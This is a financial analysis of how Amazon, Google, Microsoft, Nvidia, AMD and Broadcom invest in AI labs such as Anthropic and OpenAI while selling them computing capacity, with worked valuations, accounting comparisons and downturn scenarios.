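Amazon's reported profit and Anthropic's reported loss mostly reflect different securities, even though they look like mirror images. Amazon's profit came from preferred stock, which Anthropic never revalues. Anthropic's loss came from notes, and Amazon excludes its gains on those notes from net income. No cash moved as a result of these gains and losses, so they don't show a transfer of money between the companies.

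### How $6.2 billion of loans came to be worth $146.2 billion

Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that Amazon's notes can convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion. The notes have a principal of $6.2 billion, so the average price is about $3.37 a share, adjusted for the ten-for-one share split in September. Amazon valued each of those shares at $79.44 at the end of that month, for a total of $146.2 billion.

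Anthropic valued the same notes on the same day at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share. Some gap is normal because a borrower's estimate also accounts for its own credit risk, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a $15.7 billion gap.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's charge grew by about $22 billion between June and September, while Amazon raised its value for the notes by $48.3 billion. If those figures are comparable, Anthropic had the higher estimate in June and Amazon's estimate later overtook it. They may not be comparable, since Anthropic's first-half figure includes other instruments.

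The $8.53-a-share gap between the two companies' estimates looks less alarming given that the market price later moved five times that far in under two weeks. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above both estimates. The price fell as low as $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December it was about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

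Amazon's own accounts contain a stranger gap. At the end of September, Amazon valued the preferred stock it held at $56.40 a share and its notes at $79.44. The preferred stock valuation was close to the May funding price of $58.90, while the notes valuation already took the coming listing into account. Both valuations followed the accounting rules, but at least one was far from the price the shares would have sold for.

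### What the stake is worth at market prices

Amazon's valuations reveal how many shares it has a claim on:

- Notes: $146.2 billion ÷ $79.44 = 1.84 billion shares
- Preferred stock: $92.5 billion ÷ $56.40 = 1.64 billion shares
- Total: 3.48 billion shares

The nonvoting stock that Anthropic issues to business partners has the same economic rights as its shares that trade on Nasdaq, so the market price is a reasonable guide to its value. But Amazon couldn't sell billions of shares without pushing that price down.

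| Price per share | Notes | Preferred stock | Whole stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85, the late November low | $136 billion | $121 billion | $257 billion |
| $83, the offer price | $153 billion | $136 billion | $289 billion |
| $120, early December | $221 billion | $197 billion | $418 billion |

Each $10 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $35 billion, which is more than the $28.1 billion in operating income that all of Amazon's businesses earned in the third quarter.

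The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18.1 billion shares. Amazon's claim is 19 percent of those shares, or 17.5 percent if the 18.1 billion excludes the shares the notes could convert into. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside estimates made before the prospectus appeared were in the "mid-to-high teens", which was about right.

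All of these figures are well above the 12 percent cap. The preferred stock alone is 8 or 9 percent, which leaves room to convert notes into another 0.5 or 0.6 billion shares. By that estimate, notes covering at least 1.2 billion shares would have to remain loans unless Amazon waived the cap or sold some stock.

### What the listing changes

AllMind found in Amazon's second-quarter report that Amazon's preferred stock and notes in Anthropic both convert into nonvoting common stock when Anthropic lists, though the cap limits how much of the notes can convert. US accounting rules generally require a company to revalue shares every quarter if they have a market price, and to include the change in net income. Even if Amazon argued that its own class of shares doesn't trade, the public offering gave it a new observable price.

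Amazon's fourth-quarter profit could therefore be unusually large. If Anthropic's shares ended December at $120, the former preferred stock alone would bring a gain of about $104 billion before tax, more than Amazon's net income for all of 2025. Notes that converted at the listing would add to that gain, because Amazon would move years of accumulated gains on them into profit.

Anthropic would report the opposite for any notes still outstanding. If none were converted and the shares ended the year at $120, it would record another $90 billion charge. Conversions will reduce that charge, but a rise in the share price can still lead Anthropic to report a very large loss.

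### Is Amazon's price-to-earnings ratio really 40?

A price-to-earnings ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit, so a high ratio means investors are paying a lot for each dollar of profit. Baker argues that Amazon's reported ratio of 21 is misleading because roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rise in Anthropic's value. He says the ratio would be "close to 40" if it counted only profits from operations.

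His first figure is correct. Amazon's net income for the nine months was $113.6 billion. Its Anthropic gains were $67.3 billion before tax and about $51 billion after tax, or 45 percent of net income.

The ratio of 40 is too high. Amazon's net income for the twelve months to September was about $134.8 billion, so a ratio of 21 implies a market value of $2.83 trillion. The answer then depends on what one takes out:

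| Method | Market value | Yearly profit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $2.83 trillion | $134.8 billion | 21 |
| Subtract the gains before tax | $2.83 trillion | $67.5 billion | 42 |
| Subtract the gains after tax | $2.83 trillion | $83.7 billion | 34 |
| Subtract the stake from the market value as well | $2.57 trillion | $83.7 billion | 31 |

Subtracting Amazon's pre-tax gain on Anthropic from its after-tax profit gives a price-to-earnings ratio near 40, but this removes too much profit. Doubling the ratio of 21, on the grounds that the gain was half of profit, gives a similar result. However, the gain was half of profit over nine months, while the ratio covers twelve, and Amazon seems to have had little gain on Anthropic in the other quarter, the last of 2025.

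The bottom row is the fairest comparison. Someone who buys Amazon shares also buys part of its Anthropic stake, which was worth about $261 billion after tax at the first-day closing price. A calculation that leaves out what the stake earns should also leave out what it costs. Baker is right that Amazon is more expensive than it looks, but 31 is well below 40.

### Does the loop feed itself?

Lee and other critics suspect a feedback loop, in which AWS capacity raises Anthropic's sales, the sales raise its valuation, and the valuation raises Amazon's profit. With recent figures, an extra $1 billion a year of AWS capacity would work through the loop like this:

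1. AWS earns about $0.39 billion a year in operating profit, at its third-quarter margin.
2. Anthropic spends 55 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, its rate in the first half, so the capacity supports $1.8 billion of yearly sales.
3. Investors value Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised revenue, as they did at the offer price, which adds $40 billion to its valuation.
4. Amazon's share of that increase is about $7 billion.

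Amazon's one-time paper gain is about eighteen times the yearly profit from renting out the machines. Although that profit recurs, the critics are clearly right that Amazon has an unusual interest in this customer's growth.

But the loop depends on money that Amazon can't supply by investing in Anthropic. In step 2, customers have to pay Anthropic another $1.8 billion every year, and in step 3, outside investors have to keep paying 22 times revenue.

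Outside investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's sales after the April deal than before it. Based on the run-rate revenue that AllMind lists, the valuation was 27 times sales in February and 20.5 times in May. It was about 22 times at the listing. This is some evidence against Lee's suggestion that Amazon's commitments inflate the price these investors pay, but it isn't decisive, because investors usually pay lower multiples as a company gets bigger, and the promise of capacity may have supported the sales themselves. Still, sales growth was more than enough to account for the rise in Anthropic's valuation between February and May.

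Amazon's paper gains on its Anthropic stake bring in no cash, and Amazon subtracts them when calculating its operating cash flow. For the financing loop to repeat, those gains would have to help Amazon build more capacity. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, despite reporting large profits.

Professional investors mostly disregard paper profits, which limits the benefit of reporting them. Amazon reported second-quarter earnings of $5.75 a share against a forecast of $1.82, and Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026) explains that analysts had left the Anthropic gain out of their forecasts. About $3.50 of the $3.93 difference came from the gain on the preferred stock. In October, Amazon's shares fell 7 percent after the third-quarter results, and D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026)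 attributed the fall to worries about Amazon's core business and its use of cash. The October fall is weaker evidence that investors disregard paper profits, because that quarter's profit included almost no Anthropic gain.

Shareholders who ignore the gain in one quarter's profit should still count the stake itself, which equalled about a tenth of Amazon's market value at the offer price. The stake probably also reassures lenders, from whom Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026. Any feedback effect is more likely to work through Amazon's share price and borrowing than through its reported earnings.

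### A worked downturn

The same links can also lower profits and valuations. PitchBook (2026) estimated in the middle of the year that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent if its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, came in below 35 percent. Anthropic's margin looks far above that now, since serving customers took only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half, but a price war or a much cheaper rival could reduce it.

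The example below starts from a share price of $120 and Anthropic's AWS bills of $18 billion a year, in line with the rough estimate of $4.5 billion for the third quarter. In the setback scenario, the share price halves and Anthropic cuts its spending to the contract's average minimum. In the collapse scenario, the share price falls 75 percent and Amazon agrees to halve the minimum. For simplicity, the full $110 billion is assumed to be still outstanding at the start.

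| | Before | Setback | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share price | $120 | $60 | $30 |
| Anthropic's yearly payments to AWS | $18 billion | $11 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Anthropic's part of the AWS backlog | $110 billion | $110 billion | $55 billion |
| Value of Amazon's stake | $418 billion | $209 billion | $104 billion |

The setback would reduce AWS's annualised sales by about 4 percent and leave its backlog unchanged. The minimum helps Amazon here because it limits how far the payments can fall, a protection the share price lacks.

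In the collapse, AWS would lose 7 percent of its sales and about 10 percent of its backlog. Profit could fall by a larger percentage, because Amazon would still own the data centres. If nobody else rented the machines and costs stayed the same, the lost $12.5 billion in sales would equal about 18 percent of AWS's annualised operating income.

The stake would lose $313 billion in value, far more than the yearly loss of sales. If Amazon had already raised the former preferred stock to $120 in its accounts, it would report a loss of about $148 billion on that stock, or $112 billion after tax. Amazon earned about $84 billion in the past year, excluding its Anthropic gains. If everything happened within one year, it would report a net loss of roughly $38 billion, even though its shops and most of its cloud business were doing well. The loss on any remaining notes would reduce shareholders' equity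 but not net income. In 2022, a fall in the shares of Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, similarly helped turn Amazon's operating profit into a net loss of $2.7 billion.

Most of that $313 billion would be gains that Amazon had never turned into cash. It has put $18 billion into Anthropic, so it can't lose more cash than that on the shares unless it invests again. The data centres are a more serious worry. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and "significantly" more in 2027, according to 鲍, and it can't get that money back if a customer disappears.

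The damage to Amazon would depend on why Anthropic fell. If customers had moved to a rival, that rival would need computing power, and Amazon could rent it the same buildings and perhaps the same chips. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, OpenAI would be in trouble too. Amazon has a large investment in OpenAI, and its backlog includes $138 billion of OpenAI's earlier commitments.

The unused $15 billion facility adds another risk for Amazon, because Anthropic would have the most reason to draw on it when other investors had lost interest. Amazon could then have to put new cash into Anthropic while its existing stake was losing value, unless the full contract contains protections that Amazon's summary leaves out.

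## Other cloud companies that invest in AI labs

In April 2026, Amazon promised to invest $25 billion in Anthropic, or 23 percent of the $110 billion that Anthropic committed to spend on Amazon's cloud. In four similar deals between cloud companies and AI labs, the investment ranged from 5 to 50 percent of the spending commitment. The 50 percent deal was between Amazon and OpenAI.

| Deal | Money in | What the investor gets | What releases the money | Spending promised | How the lab can get out | Investment ÷ commitment |
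|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion | Nonvoting shares, notes above a 12% cap | Capacity that Amazon delivers (last $15 billion) | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract | 23% |
| Google and Anthropic, spring 2026 | Up to $40 billion | Nonvoting shares, notes above a 14.99% cap | Anthropic's revenue and its compute deals with third parties (last $20 billion) | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract | 33% |
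| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | About $13 billion since 2019, partly as cloud credits | About 27% of OpenAI | No new money came with the cloud deal | $250 billion | Not disclosed | 5% |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Up to $50 billion | Shares | Conditions that may include a stock market listing (last $35 billion) | $100 billion over eight years | Not disclosed | 50% |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion, of which $5 billion from Microsoft | Shares | Not disclosed | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | Serious breach, or any part Microsoft never delivers | 11% for Microsoft, 33% with Nvidia |

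The ratios are rough. Each uses the most the investor might pay, and those for the two 2026 Anthropic deals leave out the $8 billion Amazon had invested earlier and the $3 billion Google had. The Microsoft figure for OpenAI includes all investment since 2019, because no new investment came with the $250 billion commitment.

### Google's $40 billion and Anthropic's $200 billion

Press reports in April said that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. The prospectus seems to show only $30 billion. In it, Zinner found about $10.0 billion of nonvoting preferred stock that Google bought under the March agreement, and up to $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic can request until December 2030. Cape Fear Advisors found the same $20.0 billion in Alphabet's filings, listed as a commitment to "a private company".

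The missing $10 billion probably went into Anthropic's May funding round. Rijo reported from the contracts attached to the prospectus that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Adding the first $10 billion makes $40 billion. Cloud companies other than Amazon put $10 billion they had already promised into the May round. If that money was Google's and counted toward the $30 billion, as Amazon's May purchase counted toward its own promise, $20 billion would be left. This explanation fits the amounts, but it is an inference.

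Google has probably used some of that $20 billion since. It had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the listing price, and any purchase would reduce the remaining financing by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google bought shares in the $26.0 billion private placement alongside the listing, as did Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers. Anthropic did not disclose how much each buyer bought, so between $10 billion and $20 billion of Google's financing should remain.

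The suppliers agreed to invest the $26.0 billion before they knew the share price. They then paid $83 a share, the same as the public. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that they got 38 million fewer shares than they would have at the middle of the expected price range. Unlike Amazon's purchase of cheap shares in April, this purchase had no obvious hidden discount for either side.

The spending figures are harder to reconcile. According to an earlier press report, Anthropic committed to spend $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years. In its October prospectus, Anthropic gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, then raised it to $121.3 billion a week later. Sean notes that the two companies kept amending the contract through October, which presumably explains the $6.8 billion increase.

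Anthropic has also agreed to rent more capacity on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments. If Google supplied 52 to 63 percent of that capacity, Anthropic's total spending with Google would be $200 billion. But Zinner warns that the $200 billion and the prospectus figures may cover different agreements, so the match could be a coincidence. If the $200 billion is right, Google's ratio falls from 33 to 20 percent.

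### Releasing money on revenue or on capacity

Amazon's last $15 billion becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, while Google's remaining money depends partly on whether Anthropic meets targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the money tied to it. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, though it redacted the numbers in the published contracts.

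The two conditions would work very differently in a slump. If Amazon finished a data centre for Anthropic just as businesses stopped buying Claude, Anthropic could still draw Amazon's money because the capacity had arrived, but Google could withhold its own. This gives Google's shareholders some protection, but it makes Google's facility a poor reserve for Anthropic, since the money is easiest to get when sales are already strong.

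Google's condition also partly addresses critics' worry about a customer with no income besides its suppliers' money, since such a customer would be unlikely to meet a serious revenue target. Google does have some influence over whether Anthropic meets the target, because it sells Claude to its own cloud customers and buys Claude itself. Of these, only the sales to Google's customers bring in outside money.

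The rest of Google's money depends on conditions in Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. Nobody has publicly explained these conditions in detail. Google may be helping Anthropic rent TPUs from other companies. If those companies bought the chips from Google, some of Google's investment would return to it through them, and outsiders would find that loop harder to see than Amazon's.

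The ratio excludes Alphabet's $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Under some of them, Alphabet would pay a building's owner only if the tenant failed to. Such a guarantee can help an AI lab obtain capacity. It is unclear how much of the $98.5 billion benefits Anthropic.

Google Cloud depends on Anthropic's commitment somewhat more than AWS does. The minimum commitment is about a fifth of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, a similar share to that at AWS. But it averages $16.5 billion a year, or 13 percent of Google Cloud's annualised sales, against 6 percent at AWS. The backlog also includes $16.8 billion from another customer that Google partly owns, Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake.

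Most of Google Cloud's recent growth may come from sources other than Anthropic. Its revenue rose by $15.6 billion, or 103 percent, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute from all its suppliers in that quarter. Even if Google had received all of it, more than a third of the increase would have come from other sources.

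### Alphabet's gains

Alphabet recorded a gain of $99.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its stakes in other companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Alphabet doesn't publish how much of this came from each company, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for Anthropic's share from its filings.

1. All of Alphabet's holdings in private companies equal about 31 percent of its yearly revenue, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation. That is about $125 billion, so its Anthropic stake can't be worth more in its accounts.
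2. The price of Anthropic's shares rose about 2.4-fold between the February and May funding rounds. A holding worth $125 billion after the increase was worth about $53 billion before it.
3. The gain from Anthropic was therefore at most about $72 billion, and at least $27 billion came from SpaceX and other investments.

At the May price, $125 billion would buy about 2.1 billion shares, while Amazon has a claim on 3.48 billion. So Amazon probably owns considerably more of Anthropic than Google does, despite its lower cap, because much of Amazon's claim is in notes that haven't converted.

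Alphabet's profit is more exposed than Amazon's to Anthropic's share price because Amazon records gains on its Anthropic notes outside net income. Google holds no Anthropic notes, since Amazon owns all that remain, and gains on ordinary investments in shares go straight into net income. If Google has 2.1 billion shares and they end December at $120, Alphabet could report a pre-tax gain of up to $130 billion in the fourth quarter, more than three times its third-quarter operating profit of $40.6 billion.

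In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. Its net income fell 24 percent even though its operating profit rose 30 percent. 凤凰网 links the loss to both SpaceX and Anthropic, but Anthropic is an unlikely cause because it held no funding round in those months, and Amazon adjusted the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by only $39 million. SpaceX, which had published its prospectus earlier in the year, is a more likely cause.

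### Credits instead of cash

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. By the autumn of 2025, it had promised about $13 billion and paid $11.6 billion of that. Semafor reported in 2023 that a large part of the investment came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Unlike cash, Azure credits can be spent only on Azure, so Microsoft has clearly funded all the computing they pay for. Suppose a cloud company gives a lab $10 of credits in exchange for shares, and the lab uses the credits to train a model. The computing costs the cloud company $7.50 to provide, and the shares may or may not be worth $10. If the company records $10 of revenue, it reports a profit of $2.50 on a sale that brought in no cash.

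The part of Microsoft's investment that came as credits fits the phrase "funding its own sales" better than anything in Amazon's April deal, in which Amazon invests cash. The credits still provided real computing, though, and a young lab would have bought something like it anyway.

In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing, and within a week OpenAI had signed its first large contract with AWS. The Azure commitment therefore looks more like a concession OpenAI made so it could buy elsewhere than like Microsoft's investment returning to it as revenue.

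Microsoft's ratio of 5 percent is the lowest in the table, but this doesn't make its deal the safest. OpenAI has to get the other 95 percent from customers and other investors, and Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI's business. At the end of 2025, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion commercial backlog, more than twice Anthropic's share at AWS.

### How Microsoft records OpenAI's losses

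Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company, usually because it owns between 20 and 50 percent. Each quarter, Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss. Unlike Amazon with its Anthropic shares, Microsoft doesn't raise the value of its stake whenever new investors pay a higher price.

This makes circular sales much less flattering. If a lab spends another $100 of investors' money on computing that costs the supplier $75 to provide, and earns nothing from it, the lab's loss grows by $100.

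| | Supplier revalues its shares, like Amazon | Supplier owns 27% and uses the equity method, like Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +$100 | +$100 |
| Cost of the computing | −$75 | −$75 |
| Share of the lab's extra loss | $0 | −$27 |
| Profit before tax | +$25 | −$2 |

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Under the same accounting method, OpenAI's restructuring added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the following quarter, because other investors had paid far more for their shares than the value Microsoft had recorded for its own.

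The losses do not reduce Microsoft's cloud revenue or its operating profit, which many investors watch more closely than net income. Microsoft also publishes a profit figure that excludes OpenAI. Still, its net income reflects some of the cost of OpenAI's spending as well as the sales to OpenAI. Amazon's net income shows no comparable cost for Anthropic until its shares in Anthropic fall in value.

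### Amazon's larger promise to OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion AWS contract. Amazon's full investment could cover half of the new spending, or 36 percent of the $138 billion total. If Amazon invests only the first $15 billion, those shares fall to 15 and 11 percent.

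Amazon's promise also made up nearly half of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced that day. By comparison, Amazon supplied about 8 percent of the money that came into Anthropic in the first half of 2026. On these numbers, the critics have a stronger case against Amazon's deal with OpenAI than against its deal with Anthropic.

The conditions could weaken that case. Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. A listing would let OpenAI raise a lot of other money around the time it received Amazon's. The payment also wouldn't be tied directly to how much computing AWS had delivered, whereas Amazon's remaining money for Anthropic is.

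### Firm and cancellable spending

The ratio of investment to committed spending is reliable only if the commitment is binding. If OpenAI could cancel half of its new $100 billion AWS contract, Amazon's $50 billion investment would equal all the spending OpenAI was bound to make.

The terms of Anthropic's compute contracts are public and mostly strict. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of these contracts as non-cancellable, including the minimums at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic is the only buyer in its list with contracts marked non-cancellable. It lists $730.4 billion of contracts for OpenAI but gives no cancellation terms for most of them. OpenAI hasn't filed a public prospectus, so its contracts may be just as strict.

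Strict terms support both sides of the circularity debate. They guarantee that the supplier's investment comes with sales, which is what critics object to. But they also oblige the lab to keep paying long after it has spent the supplier's money, which it can do only with money from other sources.

Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is easier to leave than its contracts with Amazon and Google. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic said that its February 2026 funding round included part of this money. Anthropic's spending under the Microsoft contract didn't begin until November 2026. By then its spending commitment had grown from $30 billion to at least $44.9 billion, which reduced Microsoft's maximum investment from 17 to 11 percent of the commitment.

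Anthropic may spend less than that minimum, because it can cancel capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving late. If part of that capacity was meant for Anthropic, Microsoft could lose some of the promised spending.

Nvidia's part of the deal is less direct because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys the Nvidia chips that provide it. Including Nvidia's $10 billion raises the ratio to 33 percent, but Microsoft would have bought many of those chips for other customers if Anthropic hadn't signed.

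### Do rival suppliers weaken the charge or multiply it?

Anthropic buys computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and manages their chips as "a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). All three companies also own shares in Anthropic, sell Claude and offer AI models that compete with it.

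This weakens the charge against any single supplier. If Anthropic divided its compute spending in proportion to its $895.4 billion of commitments, 12 cents of each dollar would go to Amazon and the rest to other suppliers, including Amazon's closest competitors. Giving Anthropic cash would therefore be an inefficient way for Amazon to increase its own sales, unless a contract guaranteed those sales. The contract does so by setting a minimum spend, so it matters more to AWS's revenue than where Anthropic spends Amazon's cash.

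The circular financing charge hardly changes when it is applied to the cloud companies as a group. If two suppliers each invest $10 in a lab and each sell it $40 of computing, investment equals 25 percent of sales for each supplier and for the pair. The lab could spend each supplier's $10 at the other, so that neither funds its own sales, but together they would still have supplied $20 of the $80 they received.

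Amazon, Google and Microsoft have promised to invest up to $70 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with them, so their investments could cover about 25 percent of that spending. Adding suppliers increases both the investment and the spending without making the arrangement more circular, but it exposes more companies to Anthropic's results. A failure at Anthropic would affect the backlogs of all three cloud companies in the same year, and one good funding round can raise the profits of both Amazon and Alphabet.

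Competition between the three also makes it harder for a supplier to inflate its revenue by overcharging a lab it has invested in. A lab that can choose between Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips has little reason to accept a bad price. Anthropic had that choice when it signed, but now it can move only the work that exceeds its minimums. Those minimums total about $34 billion a year on average across the three companies, close to the $39 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Unless its spending keeps growing quickly, little of it will be open to competition.

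## Chip makers that finance their customers

Chip makers finance AI companies mainly by buying shares in them, giving them shares in the chip maker, lending to them, or guaranteeing their debts. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, has the most money at stake, with guarantees of up to $118 billion in October 2026. Broadcom's credit line for Anthropic is smaller but more circular, because Anthropic can use it only to pay Broadcom.

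| Form | Main case | What the supplier provides | When it provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the customer | Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion, after a plan for up to $100 billion | In a funding round |
| The supplier's own shares | AMD and OpenAI | Rights to as many as 160 million AMD shares | As OpenAI buys chips and AMD's share price reaches targets |
| Credit | Broadcom and Anthropic | Up to $42 billion | When rent falls due |
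| Guarantees | Nvidia and data centre projects | Up to $118 billion | If a partner defaults |

### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would pay in stages as each gigawatt came into use, an average of up to $10 billion per gigawatt.

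Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told analysts a month earlier that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's investment could therefore have covered about 29 percent of its sales to the project, compared with 23 percent in Amazon's April deal with Anthropic. OpenAI would still have needed about $25 billion per gigawatt from other sources to buy Nvidia's systems, and more for buildings and power.

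The announced deal was a letter of intent, which Nvidia and OpenAI never turned into a $100 billion contract. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in the same funding round as Amazon. According to press reports, this money did not depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI installed. Huang said the following month that the larger investment probably would not happen, because OpenAI was expected to go public. OpenAI described the money in that round as committed capital, which can include money investors have promised but not yet paid, so the announcement doesn't show how much of the $30 billion Nvidia had paid.

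Diagrams of circular deals that included the $100 billion in 2025 were therefore counting at least $70 billion that never arrived as equity. But Nvidia's support for OpenAI didn't shrink as much as this suggests. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data centre campus that OpenAI will use. The shares and the guarantee together total up to $135 billion, more than the original plan, although Nvidia would pay out on the guarantee only if something went wrong.

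### AMD pays with its own shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, made its deal with OpenAI two weeks after Nvidia's announcement. OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 percent of the company, at one cent each.

OpenAI earns the AMD shares in portions as its chip purchases grow from 1 gigawatt to 6. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

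This reverses the usual arrangement, since the supplier normally ends up owning part of the customer. AMD held only about $7 billion in cash at the time, so it could not have matched Nvidia's cash offer, but it could issue shares without spending any cash. It also badly needed a famous customer to show that its chips were a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Investors evidently approved, as AMD's shares rose 24 percent on the day, from about $165 to $204, adding about $63 billion to its market value. All the shares that OpenAI could earn were worth about $33 billion at the new price.

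OpenAI can sell the shares it earns and use the cash to buy more chips. That cash would come from people buying AMD shares on the stock market, not from AMD. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because each owns a smaller part of the company.

The warrants reduce AMD's revenue because they count as a payment to a customer, who can buy the shares for only a cent each. AMD values the warrants on the date it grants them and subtracts that value from revenue as it delivers the chips. Later changes in AMD's share price don't alter the deduction.

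Suppose a customer buys $100 of chips and earns warrants that were worth $20 on the grant date:

| AMD's share price since the grant | Cash from the customer | Revenue AMD reports | Value of the shares the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $100 | $80 | $10 |
| Stays the same | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Doubles | $100 | $80 | $40 |

If AMD had instead paid $20 for $20 worth of the customer's shares, it would have reported the full $100 in revenue. The accounting for warrants therefore results in lower reported revenue for the supplier and makes visible the kind of discount that critics worry is hidden. It still understates the discount if AMD's shares do well.

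At $165 a share, all 160 million shares were worth $26.4 billion. The amount AMD deducts from its sales should be lower, because OpenAI may never meet the conditions. If OpenAI bought $100 billion of chips, the deduction would be at most about 26 percent of those sales. At $600 a share, OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion, almost as much as it paid for the chips. AMD's other shareholders would probably not object, because their shares would be worth about $700 billion more than before the deal.

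AMD made a nearly identical agreement with Meta in February 2026, for another 6 gigawatts of chips and up to another 160 million shares. AMD can't keep making such agreements indefinitely, because these two already cover shares equal to about a fifth of those that existed before the first one.

### Broadcom's notes can pay only Broadcom

Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into chips that a factory can make, as Tom's Hardware explains. Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay this rent with up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash. A week later, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, arriving from 2027.

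The arrangement works like this:

1. Anthropic's quarterly rent to Broadcom falls due.
2. Anthropic issues a note for some or all of the amount.
3. Broadcom accepts the note as payment. The contract forbids it to pay out any of the money in cash.
4. Each quarter, Broadcom adds interest to what Anthropic owes, at a yearly rate of 9 percent.

The rate rises to 13 percent on notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", as Rijo found in the published agreement. Because Anthropic pays interest on earlier interest, $1 billion of rent grows steadily:

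| Time since the rent fell due | Owed at 9 percent | Owed at 13 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The five-year figure at 9 percent is $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰, because interest compounds at 2.25 percent a quarter for twenty quarters. If the $1 billion were spread evenly over five years of rent, Anthropic would owe about $1.25 billion at the end, because the later payments would gather interest for less time.

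This arrangement is much more directly circular than Amazon's. Nobody can trace Amazon's cash to a particular AWS bill, but each dollar of a Broadcom note cancels a dollar of Broadcom's own bill, so Broadcom finances 100 percent of that bill. Broadcom could report rent as revenue, and later the interest as income, for years before it received any cash. This isn't round-tripping, because the equipment would be real and Broadcom would have to judge that Anthropic was likely to pay. But a reader who looked only at Broadcom's revenue wouldn't see how much of it Anthropic had not yet paid in cash.

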